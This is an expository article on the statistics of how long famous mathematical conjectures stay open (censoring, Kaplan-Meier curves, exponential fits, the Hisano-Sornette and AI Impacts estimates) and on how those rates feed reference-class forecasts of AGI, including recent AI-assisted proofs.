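# How long famous mathematical conjectures stay open, and their use in forecasting artificial general intelligence

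## Measuring a waiting time when many cases are still waiting

A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed but nobody has yet proved or disproved. Conjectures can stay open for anything from a few months to centuries. Mathematicians usually record who proposed a conjecture and who settled it, so it is possible to work out how long a famous one stayed open. Since 2010 several researchers have collected these dates and estimated the chance that a well-known open conjecture is settled in any given year, with results at or slightly below one per cent. Forecasters have used these estimates as a rough guide to other hard intellectual problems. In 2021 Tom Davidson used one in a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

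Using a list of dates to estimate a conjecture's yearly chance of being resolved takes some care, because any fair list includes conjectures that are still open, and nobody knows how long those will take.

### What counts as resolving a conjecture

A conjecture is resolved when someone proves or disproves it. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured, as part of a more general claim, that no four fifth powers sum to a fifth power. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample in 1966, 197 years later. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) calculate the time to resolution for proofs and disproofs alike as the year of resolution minus the year of statement. For an open conjecture, they can record only its age so far.

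Fermat's Last Theorem is the best-known resolved case. In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but a colleague checking it found a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the gap in 1994, and the proof was published in 1995. Counting from the margin note to publication gives 358 years. One could reasonably start the count in 1670, when Fermat's son published the note, or end it in 1994. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the announcement of a significant proof is usually followed by months of further work, but a year or two of uncertainty about the end date matters little in a wait of centuries.

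The Riemann hypothesis was until very recently the standard example of an open problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which affects how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several proof checkers had accepted an exported copy of the argument. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Experts had already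 vetted that statement.

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, if a correct proof is enough to resolve it. Some people want more than correctness. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, remarked in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is right without knowing what the proof is. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, accepts in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the announcement was of historic significance, but expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its prize rules, as summarised in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a delay of at least two years after publication. No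 journal had published a complete human-readable account by early December, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the prize's standard can't be met before the end of 2028, which would make the wait at least 169 years. Here, a conjecture counts as resolved once it has a correct proof, so the Riemann hypothesis is counted as resolved, as Fermat's Last Theorem is.

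Goldbach's conjecture can be counted as still open. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and this was still unproved 284 years later, when 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, appeared on 21 September. The report covered a claimed AI proof of a weaker statement, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors. Proving a weaker statement does not end the waiting time for the original conjecture. Similarly, the results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 included two proofs of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as a weaker result, and the Riemann hypothesis itself stayed open for another six weeks.

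### Borrowing a frequency from other problems

A planner can estimate how long a city's first metro line will take by looking up how long other cities' first lines took. Those earlier lines form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their frequencies can guide the forecast. For an unprecedented event such as AGI, the obvious reference class is empty. The record contains only years without success, so the observed frequency is zero. Zero is a poor forecast, because every kind of event that has happened had the same record before its first occurrence. The forecaster can instead widen the class to include attempts at other ambitious goals, where able people worked for a long time without knowing whether they would succeed.

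Conjectures suit this purpose partly because mathematicians keep good records of them. The goal is stated in writing before the work starts, and mathematicians seldom disagree much about whether someone has reached it. The records also include failures. Unproved conjectures often remain famous because they are unproved, while abandoned inventions tend to be forgotten, which makes inventors as a group look more successful than they were.

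In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the forecasting project AI Impacts, Bergal writes that how long conjectures stay open may inform a first guess about AI to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics. A forecaster who classes AGI with large engineering projects will start from a different rate, and data about conjectures can't show which classification is right. The data can be used to estimate the rate at which conjectures are resolved, but even that estimate is easy to get wrong.

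### Five invented conjectures

Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 10, 50 and 100 years. The other two are still open after 60 and 180 years.

The simplest summary is the average of the three known waits, (10 + 50 + 100)/3, or about 53 years. This is certainly too low, because it leaves out the slow problems that are still open. Both open conjectures have already waited longer than 53 years, one of them more than three times as long. If someone solved both tomorrow, the five waits would average 80 years, and each further year of waiting would raise that average.

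Statisticians call the two open conjectures censored cases. Their full waiting times are unknown, but one is known to exceed 60 years and the other 180. The Riemann hypothesis was also a censored case until November 2026. A list from 2020 would have recorded it as "open at 161 years", which was true and useful even though the full waiting time was 167 years.

One way to use the censored cases is to count years of exposure. Each conjecture contributes every year in which someone could have solved it and the list would have recorded the solution. The three solved conjectures contribute 10 + 50 + 100 = 160 years and the two open ones contribute 60 + 180 = 240, for a total of 400 conjecture-years. Three resolutions in that time give a rate of 3/400 = 0.0075 a year, or about 1 in 133.

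That number estimates the annual resolution probability, which is the chance that a conjecture still open at the start of a year is proved or disproved during that year. Statisticians also call it the hazard. A continuous rate of 0.0075 gives a probability of 0.00747 over a full year because the pool of open problems shrinks slightly during the year, but the difference is negligible at rates this low.

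### The curve and the constant rate

A single rate hides any pattern in when conjectures are resolved. The survival curve shows this pattern by giving the fraction of conjectures still open at each age. If no cases were censored, counting would be enough to draw it. But the fraction of the five still open at age 100 is unknown, because the conjecture that is now 60 years old has not reached that age.

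The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the method takes all the conjectures known to have been open until that age and calculates the fraction that remained open past it. It then multiplies these fractions together.

| Age at resolution | Conjectures open just before | Fraction that gets past | Survival curve afterwards |
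|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.3 |

The conjecture that is open at age 60 counts in the first two rows because it stayed open past 10 and 50 years. It drops out before the third row because it gives no information about what happens at 100. The last step is so large because only two conjectures remain under observation by then, and one of them is solved. Excluding the open cases would make the curve drop to 0.67, then 0.33, then zero, as if no conjecture could stay open longer than a century.

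The method assumes that a censored case has the same prospects from then on as the other cases that reached its age. For conjectures this is plausible in one respect, since cases are censored on the date the list was compiled, which has nothing to do with whether a proof is near. There are no observations beyond age 180, so the curve ends there, still at 0.3. The method therefore cannot give a mean waiting time, because the mean depends on how long the last 30 per cent take.

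To go further a forecaster has to assume a shape. The simplest is the exponential model, which takes the annual resolution probability to be the same at every age. If r is the yearly rate, the fraction still open at age t is

S(t) = exp(−rt).

The mean waiting time is then 1/r. The half-life is the age at which half the conjectures have been resolved. Solving exp(−rt) = 1/2 for t gives a half-life of ln(2)/r, or about 0.69/r. With r = 0.0075, the mean is 133 years and the half-life is 92 years.

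Under this model, dividing 3 by 400 gives the rate r that makes the data most likely. A conjecture solved at age t contributes a factor r·exp(−rt) to the likelihood, and one still open at age t contributes exp(−rt). The product of the five factors is r³·exp(−400r), which is largest when r = 3/400.

The mean of 133 years can also be checked for consistency. Under a constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for 180 years has the same expected wait ahead of it as a new one. If the mean is 133 years, adding that to the ages of the two open conjectures gives expected total waits of about 193 and 313 years. The average of all five is then (10 + 50 + 100 + 193 + 313)/5, or about 133 again. The solved-only average of 53 is not consistent in this way, because adding 53 years to the age of each open case gives an average of about 101.

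The model fits the invented data well. Its estimates of the fraction still open are 0.93 at age 10, 0.69 at age 50 and 0.47 at age 100, each between the top and the bottom of the corresponding Kaplan-Meier step. But five cases are too few to rule out most smooth curves, and three resolutions give only a rough estimate of the rate. Treating the three resolutions as a random count over 400 years of exposure gives a usual 95 per cent interval of about 0.0015 to 0.022 a year, or a mean wait of 46 to roughly 650 years. More open cases would do little to narrow this interval, because the precision comes mainly from the number of resolutions.

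### Two meanings of "100 years"

The mean is longer than the half-life because a few very slow conjectures raise the mean. They don't affect the half-life, which is just the time by which half the conjectures are solved. Under the exponential model, the mean is always 1.44 times the half-life, so "conjectures take about 100 years" could refer to either the mean or the half-life.

If 100 years is the mean, the rate is 1 in 100 a year, half of all conjectures are resolved within 69 years, and 37 per cent are still open after a century. If 100 years is the half-life, the rate is about 1 in 144 a year, and 50 per cent are still open after a century. A conjecture that is open today has an 18 per cent chance of being resolved within the next 20 years if 100 years is the mean, and a 13 per cent chance if it is the half-life.

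Hisano and Sornette's figure of 100 years is an average wait, while Bergal's figure of about 100 years is a half-life.

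## 2010 to 2013: the first estimates, from 18 solved problems to 144 conjectures

Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland made the earliest of these estimates in New Scientist's issue of 25 December 2010. They looked at how long 18 solved problems had stayed open and estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024.

P versus NP is the best-known open question in computer science. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For some problems, finding an answer seems much harder than checking one. Anyone can check a finished school timetable for clashes, for example, but building one without clashes may take an enormous search. A proof either way would resolve the question. Stephen Cook stated it precisely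 in 1971. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, the computer scientists Lipton and Regan (2019) mention 1956 as an earlier possible starting date, because Kurt Gödel raised the matter that year in a letter to John von Neumann.

As Hisano and Sornette describe it, Arbesman and Courtland essentially built an approximate cumulative distribution from the 18 waits, showing what fraction of the problems had been solved within any given number of years. Counting from 1971, P versus NP would be 53 years old in 2024, so a 50 per cent chance of a solution by then means that about half of the 18 problems had taken 53 years or less. Lipton and Regan point out that the forecast used only the prominence and age of P versus NP, with no special insight into the problem. That is normal for a reference-class forecast, but it makes the result depend heavily on which past problems the forecaster includes and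 how the forecaster counts them.

### Only solved problems, and a growing profession

On the magazine's website, one reader objected that Arbesman and Courtland had "looked only at problems that actually were solved". Another replied that the method was certainly not flawed, because the critic lacked the context to judge it. The critic had the better case, because leaving out open problems makes waits look too short, as it did with the five invented conjectures. In 2010 the omitted problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 151 years, and Goldbach's conjecture, which had been open for 268.

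D. Bolton made a different objection in New Scientist on 2 February 2011. Forecasting from past waits assumes stationarity, meaning that the process that produces and resolves conjectures does not change over time. But there are far more mathematicians now than in 1850, and they have computers, a larger stock of known results, and the internet for working together. If these changes have made mathematicians faster, past waits overstate future ones, and the chance of solving P versus NP was higher than the historical record suggests.

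These objections imply errors in opposite directions, so argument alone could not show whether 50 per cent was too high or too low. More mathematicians also state more conjectures. If the number of mathematicians and the number of open conjectures grow at the same rate, each conjecture has about as many people working on it as before, and its chance of being solved needn't change. Growth would still distort the data, because it changes how many long waits anyone could have observed by now. Hisano and Sornette set out to measure that distortion.

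### 144 conjectures from Wikipedia

Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, then at ETH Zurich, started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures. They looked for the year each one was stated and, if it had been resolved, the year that happened, going back to the original source where they could. They couldn't establish the dates for 16 conjectures. That left 144, of which 60 had been resolved and 84 were still open in January 2012.

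This was eight times as many cases as Arbesman and Courtland had used, and it included open problems. Hisano and Sornette acknowledge that it wasn't a random sample. They defend their use of Wikipedia by citing a comparison in Nature that found its accuracy close to that of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The main worry, though, is that the list could leave out most of the conjectures that people settled quickly and then forgot, even if every date on it is right. Hisano and Sornette also argue that, with no better data available, working with this list was better than doing nothing and might at least show what the obstacles were.

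The number of conjectures rose by about 2 per cent a year between 1850 and 2000, tripling every 55 years. Hisano and Sornette used world population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, while accepting that it probably understates how fast the profession grew. On the curve they fitted from 1750 onwards, population grew at about 1.8 per cent a year. The similarity of the two rates suggested to them a simple picture in which each mathematician produces conjectures at a steady pace and the number of mathematicians keeps rising.

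The number of resolutions grew faster, at about 3.5 per cent a year. If every open conjecture had the same fixed chance of resolution each year, and the number of new conjectures per year had long been growing at 2 per cent, resolutions would also grow at 2 per cent. The difference could mean that mathematicians had become quicker, as Bolton suggested. It could also arise because editors of the list recall recent proofs more easily than old ones, or because the record starts with few conjectures old enough to be resolved. Hisano and Sornette don't try to separate these explanations. They say that detecting a rise in productivity would require a more realistic model of how conjectures arise.

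### Why growth makes waits look shorter

A conjecture solved today after 100 years must have been stated 100 years ago, when fewer mathematicians were stating conjectures. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2 per cent a year, it was 14 per cent of today's number 100 years ago and 37 per cent 50 years ago. Long waits are therefore rare in the data partly because few conjectures are old enough to have had one.

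Hisano and Sornette express this as a formula. Let conjectures appear at a yearly rate proportional to exp(at), where a is the growth rate, and let f(τ) be the true distribution of waiting times, so that f(τ) gives the relative frequency of a wait of τ years. A conjecture resolved in year t after a wait of τ years dates from year t − τ, when the flow was smaller than in year t by a factor of exp(−aτ). Adding up over all years of resolution gives the distribution that an observer sees among resolved conjectures:

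P(τ) = C·exp(−aτ)·f(τ),

where C is a constant that makes the total equal one. If the true waits follow the exponential model with a rate of 0.01 a year, f(τ) is proportional to exp(−0.01τ). With a = 0.02, the observed distribution is then proportional to exp(−0.03τ). A true average wait of 100 years would show up among the resolved conjectures as an average of about 33 years.

The distortion would appear even if every conjecture in history had the same chance of resolution each year, so it is not a sign that mathematicians are getting faster. It also affects the ages of open problems, because the number now open at age τ depends on how many conjectures people stated τ years ago, which again brings in the factor exp(−aτ), and on the fraction of those still open.

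Hisano and Sornette use the formula mainly to show that, whatever the true distribution of waits, the observed one can't decay more slowly than exp(−0.02τ) in the long run. Growth alone makes long waits rarer at that rate. The derivation assumes that f stays the same through history. They argue that relaxing this assumption would only strengthen the limit, because if mathematicians had become more productive, there would be even fewer long waits to observe.

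### The missing young conjectures

They then drew two survival curves, one for the waiting times of the resolved conjectures and one for the ages of the open ones, and compared both with the limit. The curve for open conjectures lay above the limit. Given their assumptions, this couldn't happen with a complete list, so they concluded that many conjectures with intermediate waits were missing. A survival curve shows fractions of a total, so when short and intermediate waits are missing, the long ones make up too large a share and the curve is too high.

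To address this, they discarded every waiting time and age below 20 years, where they expected the gaps to be worst. An exponential curve keeps its shape when its beginning is cut off, so the cut does no harm if the exponential model is right. After the cut, both curves followed the limit except for the four longest cases. Raising the threshold above 20 years made no fundamental difference.

Their later simulations use a ratio of 42 resolved conjectures to 80 open ones, which appear to be the numbers left after the cut. If so, the cut removed 18 of the 60 resolved conjectures but only 4 of the 84 open ones, so the list had just four open conjectures less than 20 years old. That is oddly few. If the number of new conjectures posed each year grows by 2 per cent annually and the resolution rate is 1 per cent, about 45 per cent of open conjectures should be under 20 years old, or about 66 alongside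 the 80 older ones. The paper does not make this calculation.

The likely reason is that a conjecture becomes famous by resisting attempts to prove it. Hisano and Sornette note that the conjectures on such lists have usually defeated many mathematicians or played a distinguished part in the subject's history. A problem solved within months of being posed rarely gets a Wikipedia entry. Their estimate therefore applies to conjectures that have already lasted long enough to become well known, and it is of little use for judging how likely a new conjecture is to be resolved in its first few years.

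### Four distributions that fit about equally well

To estimate the true waits, Hisano and Sornette generated artificial histories in which conjectures appeared at random, at a rate growing by 2 per cent a year. They gave each artificial conjecture a waiting time drawn from a chosen distribution. They then adjusted the distribution until the artificial list resembled the real one after the 20-year cut, including its ratio of resolved to open conjectures.

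They tried four families of distributions, starting with the exponential. Under the lognormal, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly fluctuating quantity with an upward drift takes to reach a fixed level. The Burr type III has a tail that shrinks only as a power of the waiting time, so it allows for some extremely long waits. The table gives their best-fit parameters. The medians, means and surviving fractions are calculated from those parameters, and the calculations aren't in the paper.

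| Distribution | Fitted parameters | Median wait | Mean wait | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | rate 0.01 a year | 69 years | 100 years | 37% | 5% |
| Lognormal | log-mean 4.2, log-deviation 1.2 | 67 years | 137 years | 37% | 11% |
| Inverse Gaussian | mean 72.25, shape 170 | 60 years | 72 years | 20% | 0.3% |
| Burr type III | c = 0.5, d = 3 | 15 years | infinite | 25% | 15% |

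Hisano and Sornette found that the distributions with exponential tails fitted slightly better, but they had too few cases for the differences to be significant. They chose the exponential distribution because it was the simplest, and reported a rate of 0.01 a year.

That is a reasonable choice for a summary, but the table shows that it leaves a lot uncertain. Under the inverse Gaussian, about 1 conjecture in 300 is still open after three centuries, compared with about 1 in 6 under the Burr distribution. The two also differ on the early years, where the cut removed the data. Under the Burr distribution, half of all conjectures are solved within 15 years, while under the inverse Gaussian hardly any are. The choice of distribution matters little for forecasting the next decade of a 50-year-old problem, but estimates of the chance that a problem is solved in its first year, or stays open for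 centuries, depend on it.

### The slope that should have been steeper

The figure of 0.01 also fits awkwardly with the growth formula. With growth of 0.02 and a true resolution rate of 0.01, the observed waits should decay at 0.03 a year. Hisano and Sornette report that the curves lie on the limit of 0.02, and they don't discuss the difference. Among conjectures that pass the 20-year cut, decay at 0.03 would leave 9 per cent open for more than a century, and decay at 0.02 would leave 20 per cent. For the 42 resolved conjectures, that is about 4 cases at the faster rate and 8 or 9 at the slower one.

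Subtracting growth of 0.02 from the observed decay of 0.02 leaves a resolution rate of about zero, which can't be right because 60 of the conjectures on the list have been resolved. At least one of the inputs must be wrong. Conjectures may have multiplied more slowly than 2 per cent a year over the full period. Hisano and Sornette warn that population growth varied a good deal over the centuries and that their constant rate is only a first approximation. Or the list may be missing conjectures well beyond the 20-year mark, which would flatten the curves that remain.

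The estimate of 0.01 depends mainly on the counts of resolved and open conjectures and on the assumed growth of 2 per cent, rather than on the slope. Under the model, the number of conjectures resolved after τ years, divided by the number now open at age τ, equals the annual resolution rate divided by the growth rate, because the factor exp(−aτ) applies to both numbers and cancels. With 42 resolved and 80 open, the resolution rate is 0.02 × 42/80, or 0.0105, almost exactly what the simulations found.

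Both inputs are uncertain. Using all 144 conjectures instead of only those that pass the cut changes the ratio to 60 to 84 and raises the resolution rate to 0.014, or 1 in 70 per year. If the ratio stays at 42 to 80 but growth and resolution together must produce the observed decay of 0.02, growth is about 0.013 and the resolution rate is about 0.007, or 1 in 145 per year. The same data can therefore support average waits from 70 to 145 years, depending on these choices, and that range doesn't include chance variation in the counts.

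The cancellation helps the exponential model in one respect. If the chance of resolution rose or fell with age, the ratio of resolved to open conjectures would also change with age, and the two curves would have different shapes. Hisano and Sornette found that the curves coincided after the cut, and took this to confirm that the underlying waits are close to exponential at long durations. They based their argument on the Palm-Khinchin relation, which is about processes with no growth, but the argument still works when growth affects both curves equally. It is weaker if the list's editors favour old open problems over old solved ones, or the reverse, because the ratio then partly reflects fame.

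The 0.02 curve shows the effect of growth in the number of conjectures, but Lipton and Regan treat it as an estimate of how fast conjectures are resolved, in a post mainly about whether old problems last longer than a constant rate implies. They read the plot as showing that a rate of 0.02 fits even better once the short waits are removed. From that rate they calculate that a century-old conjecture has only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting another 50 years. At the rate of 0.01 that Hisano and Sornette fitted, the chance is about 61 per cent.

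A few very old cases don't fit any of these interpretations. Hisano and Sornette say that about half a dozen resolved conjectures depart substantially from their best model. Lipton and Regan name two of the exceptions, Fermat's Last Theorem and the honeycomb conjecture. The honeycomb conjecture, the claim that hexagons divide a flat surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a constant resolution rate of 0.01 a year, the chance of a given conjecture staying open for 2,000 years is about 1 in 500 million. Either such a problem was much harder than average, or nobody was seriously working on it for most of that time. The second explanation seems at least partly right for the honeycomb conjecture. Counting calendar years misses this difference in effort because it treats a year in which nobody tries to solve a problem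 the same as one in which hundreds do.

### "Cannot really reject"

Later users of the 0.01 figure have sometimes had more confidence in it than its authors did. Hisano and Sornette state in their abstract that the process is too changeable, "with too little data and constraints, to allow for a meaningful conclusion." In favour of the constant rate of 0.01, they say only that they "cannot really reject" it. With so few cases, they couldn't really reject the three other distributions either.

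Their handling of growth also addresses only part of Bolton's objection. In the simulations, the number of mathematicians affects how many conjectures people state, but each conjecture's waiting time still comes from a distribution that never changes. Hisano and Sornette describe this as the distribution for a community of constant size, technology and mental ability, and call the approach naive. If more mathematicians or better methods raise the chance that a particular conjecture is solved in a given year, 0.01 is an average over a long period in which the true rate was rising, and it would be too low for the present. A forecaster in 2012 could not have estimated the size of that error from these data.

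The 2012 preprint, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, appeared in The Mathematical Intelligencer the following year with a title that reflects its negative verdict, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2013). The abstract catalogued with the article is the same as the preprint's, including the average of 100 years and the doubts. Hisano and Sornette added several references, including the papers proving the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The problem was open from 1852 until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases. It is a good example of Bolton's point, since nobody could have carried out that proof in 1900, however many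 mathematicians had tried.

The two difficulties that Hisano and Sornette identified need different remedies. The Kaplan-Meier method, which AI Impacts later used, doesn't require an assumed growth rate for new conjectures. But it can't correct for conjectures missing from the list, and it doesn't by itself show whether the chance of resolution has changed over time.

### What happened to P versus NP

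Despite these warnings, Hisano and Sornette gave a best guess of 41 per cent for the probability that someone would resolve P versus NP by 2024. They judged Arbesman and Courtland's 50 per cent "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude.

They say they combined the rate of 0.01 with the growth in the number of mathematicians. But the constant rate with no growth also gives 41 per cent over the 53 years from Cook's paper in 1971 to 2024, since 1 − exp(−0.53) = 0.41. If they calculated it this way, they used the wrong probability, because this is the chance, judged from 1971, that a conjecture stated that year is resolved within 53 years. By January 2012, 41 of those years had passed and P versus NP was still open.

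Most of the 41 per cent comes from those 41 years. At a rate of 0.01, a conjecture from 1971 has a 34 per cent chance of being solved before 2012 and only a 7.5 per cent chance of being solved between 2012 and 2024. It has a 66 per cent chance of still being open in 2012. If it is, its chance of being solved in the remaining 12 years is 7.5/66, or about 11 per cent. The direct calculation, 1 − exp(−0.12), gives the same answer. Hisano and Sornette don't give this figure, but their model implies it for a forecast made in 2012.

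The correction also makes the disputed starting date irrelevant. Counting from Gödel's letter in 1956 would raise the uncorrected figure from 41 to 49 per cent. The corrected figure is 11 per cent for either date, because with a constant rate, the age of a problem known to be open in 2012 makes no difference.

The choice of the exponential doesn't explain the gap either. For a problem still open after 41 years, the lognormal distribution in the table gives a 12 per cent chance of a solution in the next 12 years, the Burr distribution 9 per cent and the inverse Gaussian 21 per cent. The exponential would reach 41 per cent only with an annual rate of about 0.044, more than four times the fitted value. Someone could argue for a rate that high because P versus NP attracts exceptional talent, or because modern mathematicians are much faster than their predecessors, but the 144 conjectures don't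 provide the evidence that argument would need.

The P versus NP problem was still unresolved at the end of 2024, and there had been few signs that a resolution was coming. *our thoughts on pnp* (January 2020), a post on Lipton and Regan's blog, described how little anyone had proved about the limits of computation in general. Even for a class of problems much larger than NP, nobody had ruled out solving them with circuits whose size grows only in proportion to the length of the input. Proving that P and NP differ would normally require showing that far greater resources are not enough for NP, the smaller class.

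P versus NP was still open in June 2026, when a writer on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) said that AI would not produce a proof soon. He didn't expect any proof in his lifetime, whether from people, machines or both together, and argued that there was a huge gap between the combinatorial problems AI had been solving and the Clay Millennium Prize Problems.

One failed forecast is weak evidence about the method behind it. If P versus NP had a 50 per cent chance of being solved by the end of 2024, it had a 50 per cent chance of staying open; if the chance of a solution was 11 per cent, it had an 89 per cent chance of staying open. The outcome therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one. It is even weaker evidence about the annual rate, because a rate of 0.005 would have given the problem a 94 per cent chance of staying open, compared with 89 per cent for a rate of 0.01.

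## 2014 to 2020: the AI Impacts survival curve

In 2014 AI Impacts began its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia. It recorded when each conjecture was proposed and, where applicable, when it was resolved. In 2020 the project marked the conjectures whose status had changed, and Bergal published the result that April.

AI Impacts drew the survival curve with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, and an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely matched it. In a summary, Bergal rounds the half-life to "about 100 years" and limits the claim to conjectures that people remember as notable.

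### From 117 years to 1 in 169

If conjectures are resolved at a constant rate, a half-life of 117 years means an annual resolution probability of 0.693/117 = 0.0059, or about 1 in 169, and a mean wait of 169 years. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy gives the annual probability as about 1 in 170.

Rounding the half-life to 100 years, as the summary does, raises the rate to 1 in 144.

| Estimate | Annual rate | Half-life | Mean wait | Resolved within 10 years | Still open after 100 years | Still open after 300 years |
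|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 preprint | 1 in 100 | 69 years | 100 years | 10% | 37% | 5% |
| 2020 summary, rounded | 1 in 144 | 100 years | 144 years | 7% | 50% | 13% |
| 2020 fit | 1 in 169 | 117 years | 169 years | 6% | 55% | 17% |

The rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 169 differ by a factor of 1.7. The difference hardly matters over a decade, but after three centuries the 2020 fit predicts that more than three times as many conjectures will still be open.

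### Why two lists from Wikipedia differ by a factor of 1.7

Most of the gap seems to come from how the two groups calculated their rates. The lists probably also contain different conjectures, since the compilers worked at different times and made their own decisions about doubtful dates.

One can check this roughly by dividing resolutions by years of exposure in the 2012 data, as with the five invented conjectures. After the 20-year cut, both of Hisano and Sornette's curves fell by about 2 per cent a year, apart from the four longest cases. At that rate, the average case lasts 1/0.02 = 50 years beyond the cut. If 42 resolved and 80 open conjectures remained, they contributed 122 × 50 = 6,100 conjecture-years after age 20. Dividing 42 by 6,100 gives 0.0069 a year, or 1 in 145, which matches the lower rate obtained from the slope of the curves.

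Putting the short cases back hardly changes the answer. The 122 older conjectures each add another 20 years, or 2,440 in total, and the 22 younger ones add perhaps 10 years each, or 220. That makes 60 resolutions in 8,760 conjecture-years, or one per 146 conjecture-years.

Hisano and Sornette arrived at 1 in 100 because the conjectures in their simulations were younger than the ones on their list, although the numbers of resolved and open conjectures matched. Simulated waits and ages fall off at 0.03 a year, so the average case lasts only 33 years beyond the cut. Dividing the same 42 resolutions by the resulting total of about 4,100 conjecture-years gives 0.01.

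The lower figure uses the recorded ages, so it is more credible if the list is reasonably complete. The higher figure could still be right if, as Hisano and Sornette suspected, the list lacks many conjectures of intermediate age, because including them would bring the average age down towards the simulated average.

This method gives a rate of 1 in 145 for the 2012 list and 1 in 169 for the 2020 list, a difference of about 16 per cent. With 60 resolutions, chance alone can easily move a rate by 25 per cent in either direction, so this difference is not good evidence of a real disagreement. The lists also don't independently confirm each other, because both come from Wikipedia and must share many entries.

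### The conjecture that took 750 years

The last point on the AI Impacts curve is at 750 years, where the fraction still open is zero. Bergal left this point out of the fit because the spreadsheet function she used works with logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. She notes that the point still seems to agree reasonably well with the exponential. The fitted curve leaves 1.2 per cent of conjectures open at that age, which is hard to tell from zero by eye on an ordinary graph but infinitely far from it on the logarithmic scale used for the fit.

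A Kaplan-Meier curve reaches zero only if the conjecture with the longest wait has been resolved. This curve does reach zero, so if AI Impacts applied the method correctly, the list had no open conjecture more than 750 years old.

The question of whether an odd perfect number exists is a well-known candidate for such an entry. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody has found an odd one or proved that none exists. Nicomachus of Gerasa took perfect numbers to be even in about 100 CE, which would make the problem roughly 1,900 years old. AI Impacts must have either omitted it or dated it from a later writer. Jacques Lefèvre, for example, claimed in 1496 that Euclid's rule for making perfect numbers, which yields only even ones, produces all of them. Omission seems more likely, because mathematicians usually pose the problem as a question and its name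 doesn't include "conjecture".

Bergal doesn't identify the conjecture that took 750 years. One candidate is the statement that every even perfect number has Euclid's form. Ibn al-Haytham believed this around the year 1000 but could not prove it, and Leonhard Euler proved it in the eighteenth century. Other old statements might also fit.

The honeycomb conjecture can't be on the list with its ancient date either, because the curve would then extend to about 2,000 years. A single case this old adds a lot to total exposure. The rough calculation for the 2012 data treated the honeycomb conjecture as an average case. Counting its full wait instead adds nearly 2,000 conjecture-years and lowers the rate from 1 in 145 to about 1 in 190. An open problem from 100 CE would have a similar effect on a list of that size.

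It isn't clear that a forecaster should count those years, since few people, if any, were working on the problem for most of them. Leaving out the oldest cases is defensible when estimating the rate under sustained effort, but the same rule should apply to solved and open cases. The compiler may not have followed such a rule if the list includes a solved conjecture from around the year 1000 but no open one from the year 100.

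### Fitting a line to the logarithms

An exponential curve becomes a straight line when one takes logarithms:

ln S(t) = −rt.

AI Impacts used the LOGEST function in Google Sheets, which takes the logarithm of each point on the survival curve and finds the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The slope of the line gives the rate. This method is quick and sensible for a first look, but it gives every point the same weight, however few conjectures the point is based on.

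Suppose someone follows 100 conjectures until all are resolved. When half are still open, the typical chance error in the surviving fraction is about 10 per cent of its value. When only five are left, the error is about 44 per cent. A fit weighted for this error would give the later point about one nineteenth of the weight of the earlier one. An unweighted fit gives them equal weight, and points at the far end also affect the slope more than points near the middle. Bergal warns that the last hundred years of the data contain few points and could easily be inaccurate.

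The effect is large for the five invented conjectures. Fitting a line to the logarithms of the three values on their survival curve gives a slope of −0.011 a year, or a half-life of 63 years, whereas counting exposure gives 92 years. The line is too steep because the curve's last step is large, and that step depends on only two conjectures.

With more cases, the two methods would usually agree more closely. The estimated rate can also be too low if a few problems that stay open for a very long time keep the end of the curve high, which makes the line too shallow.

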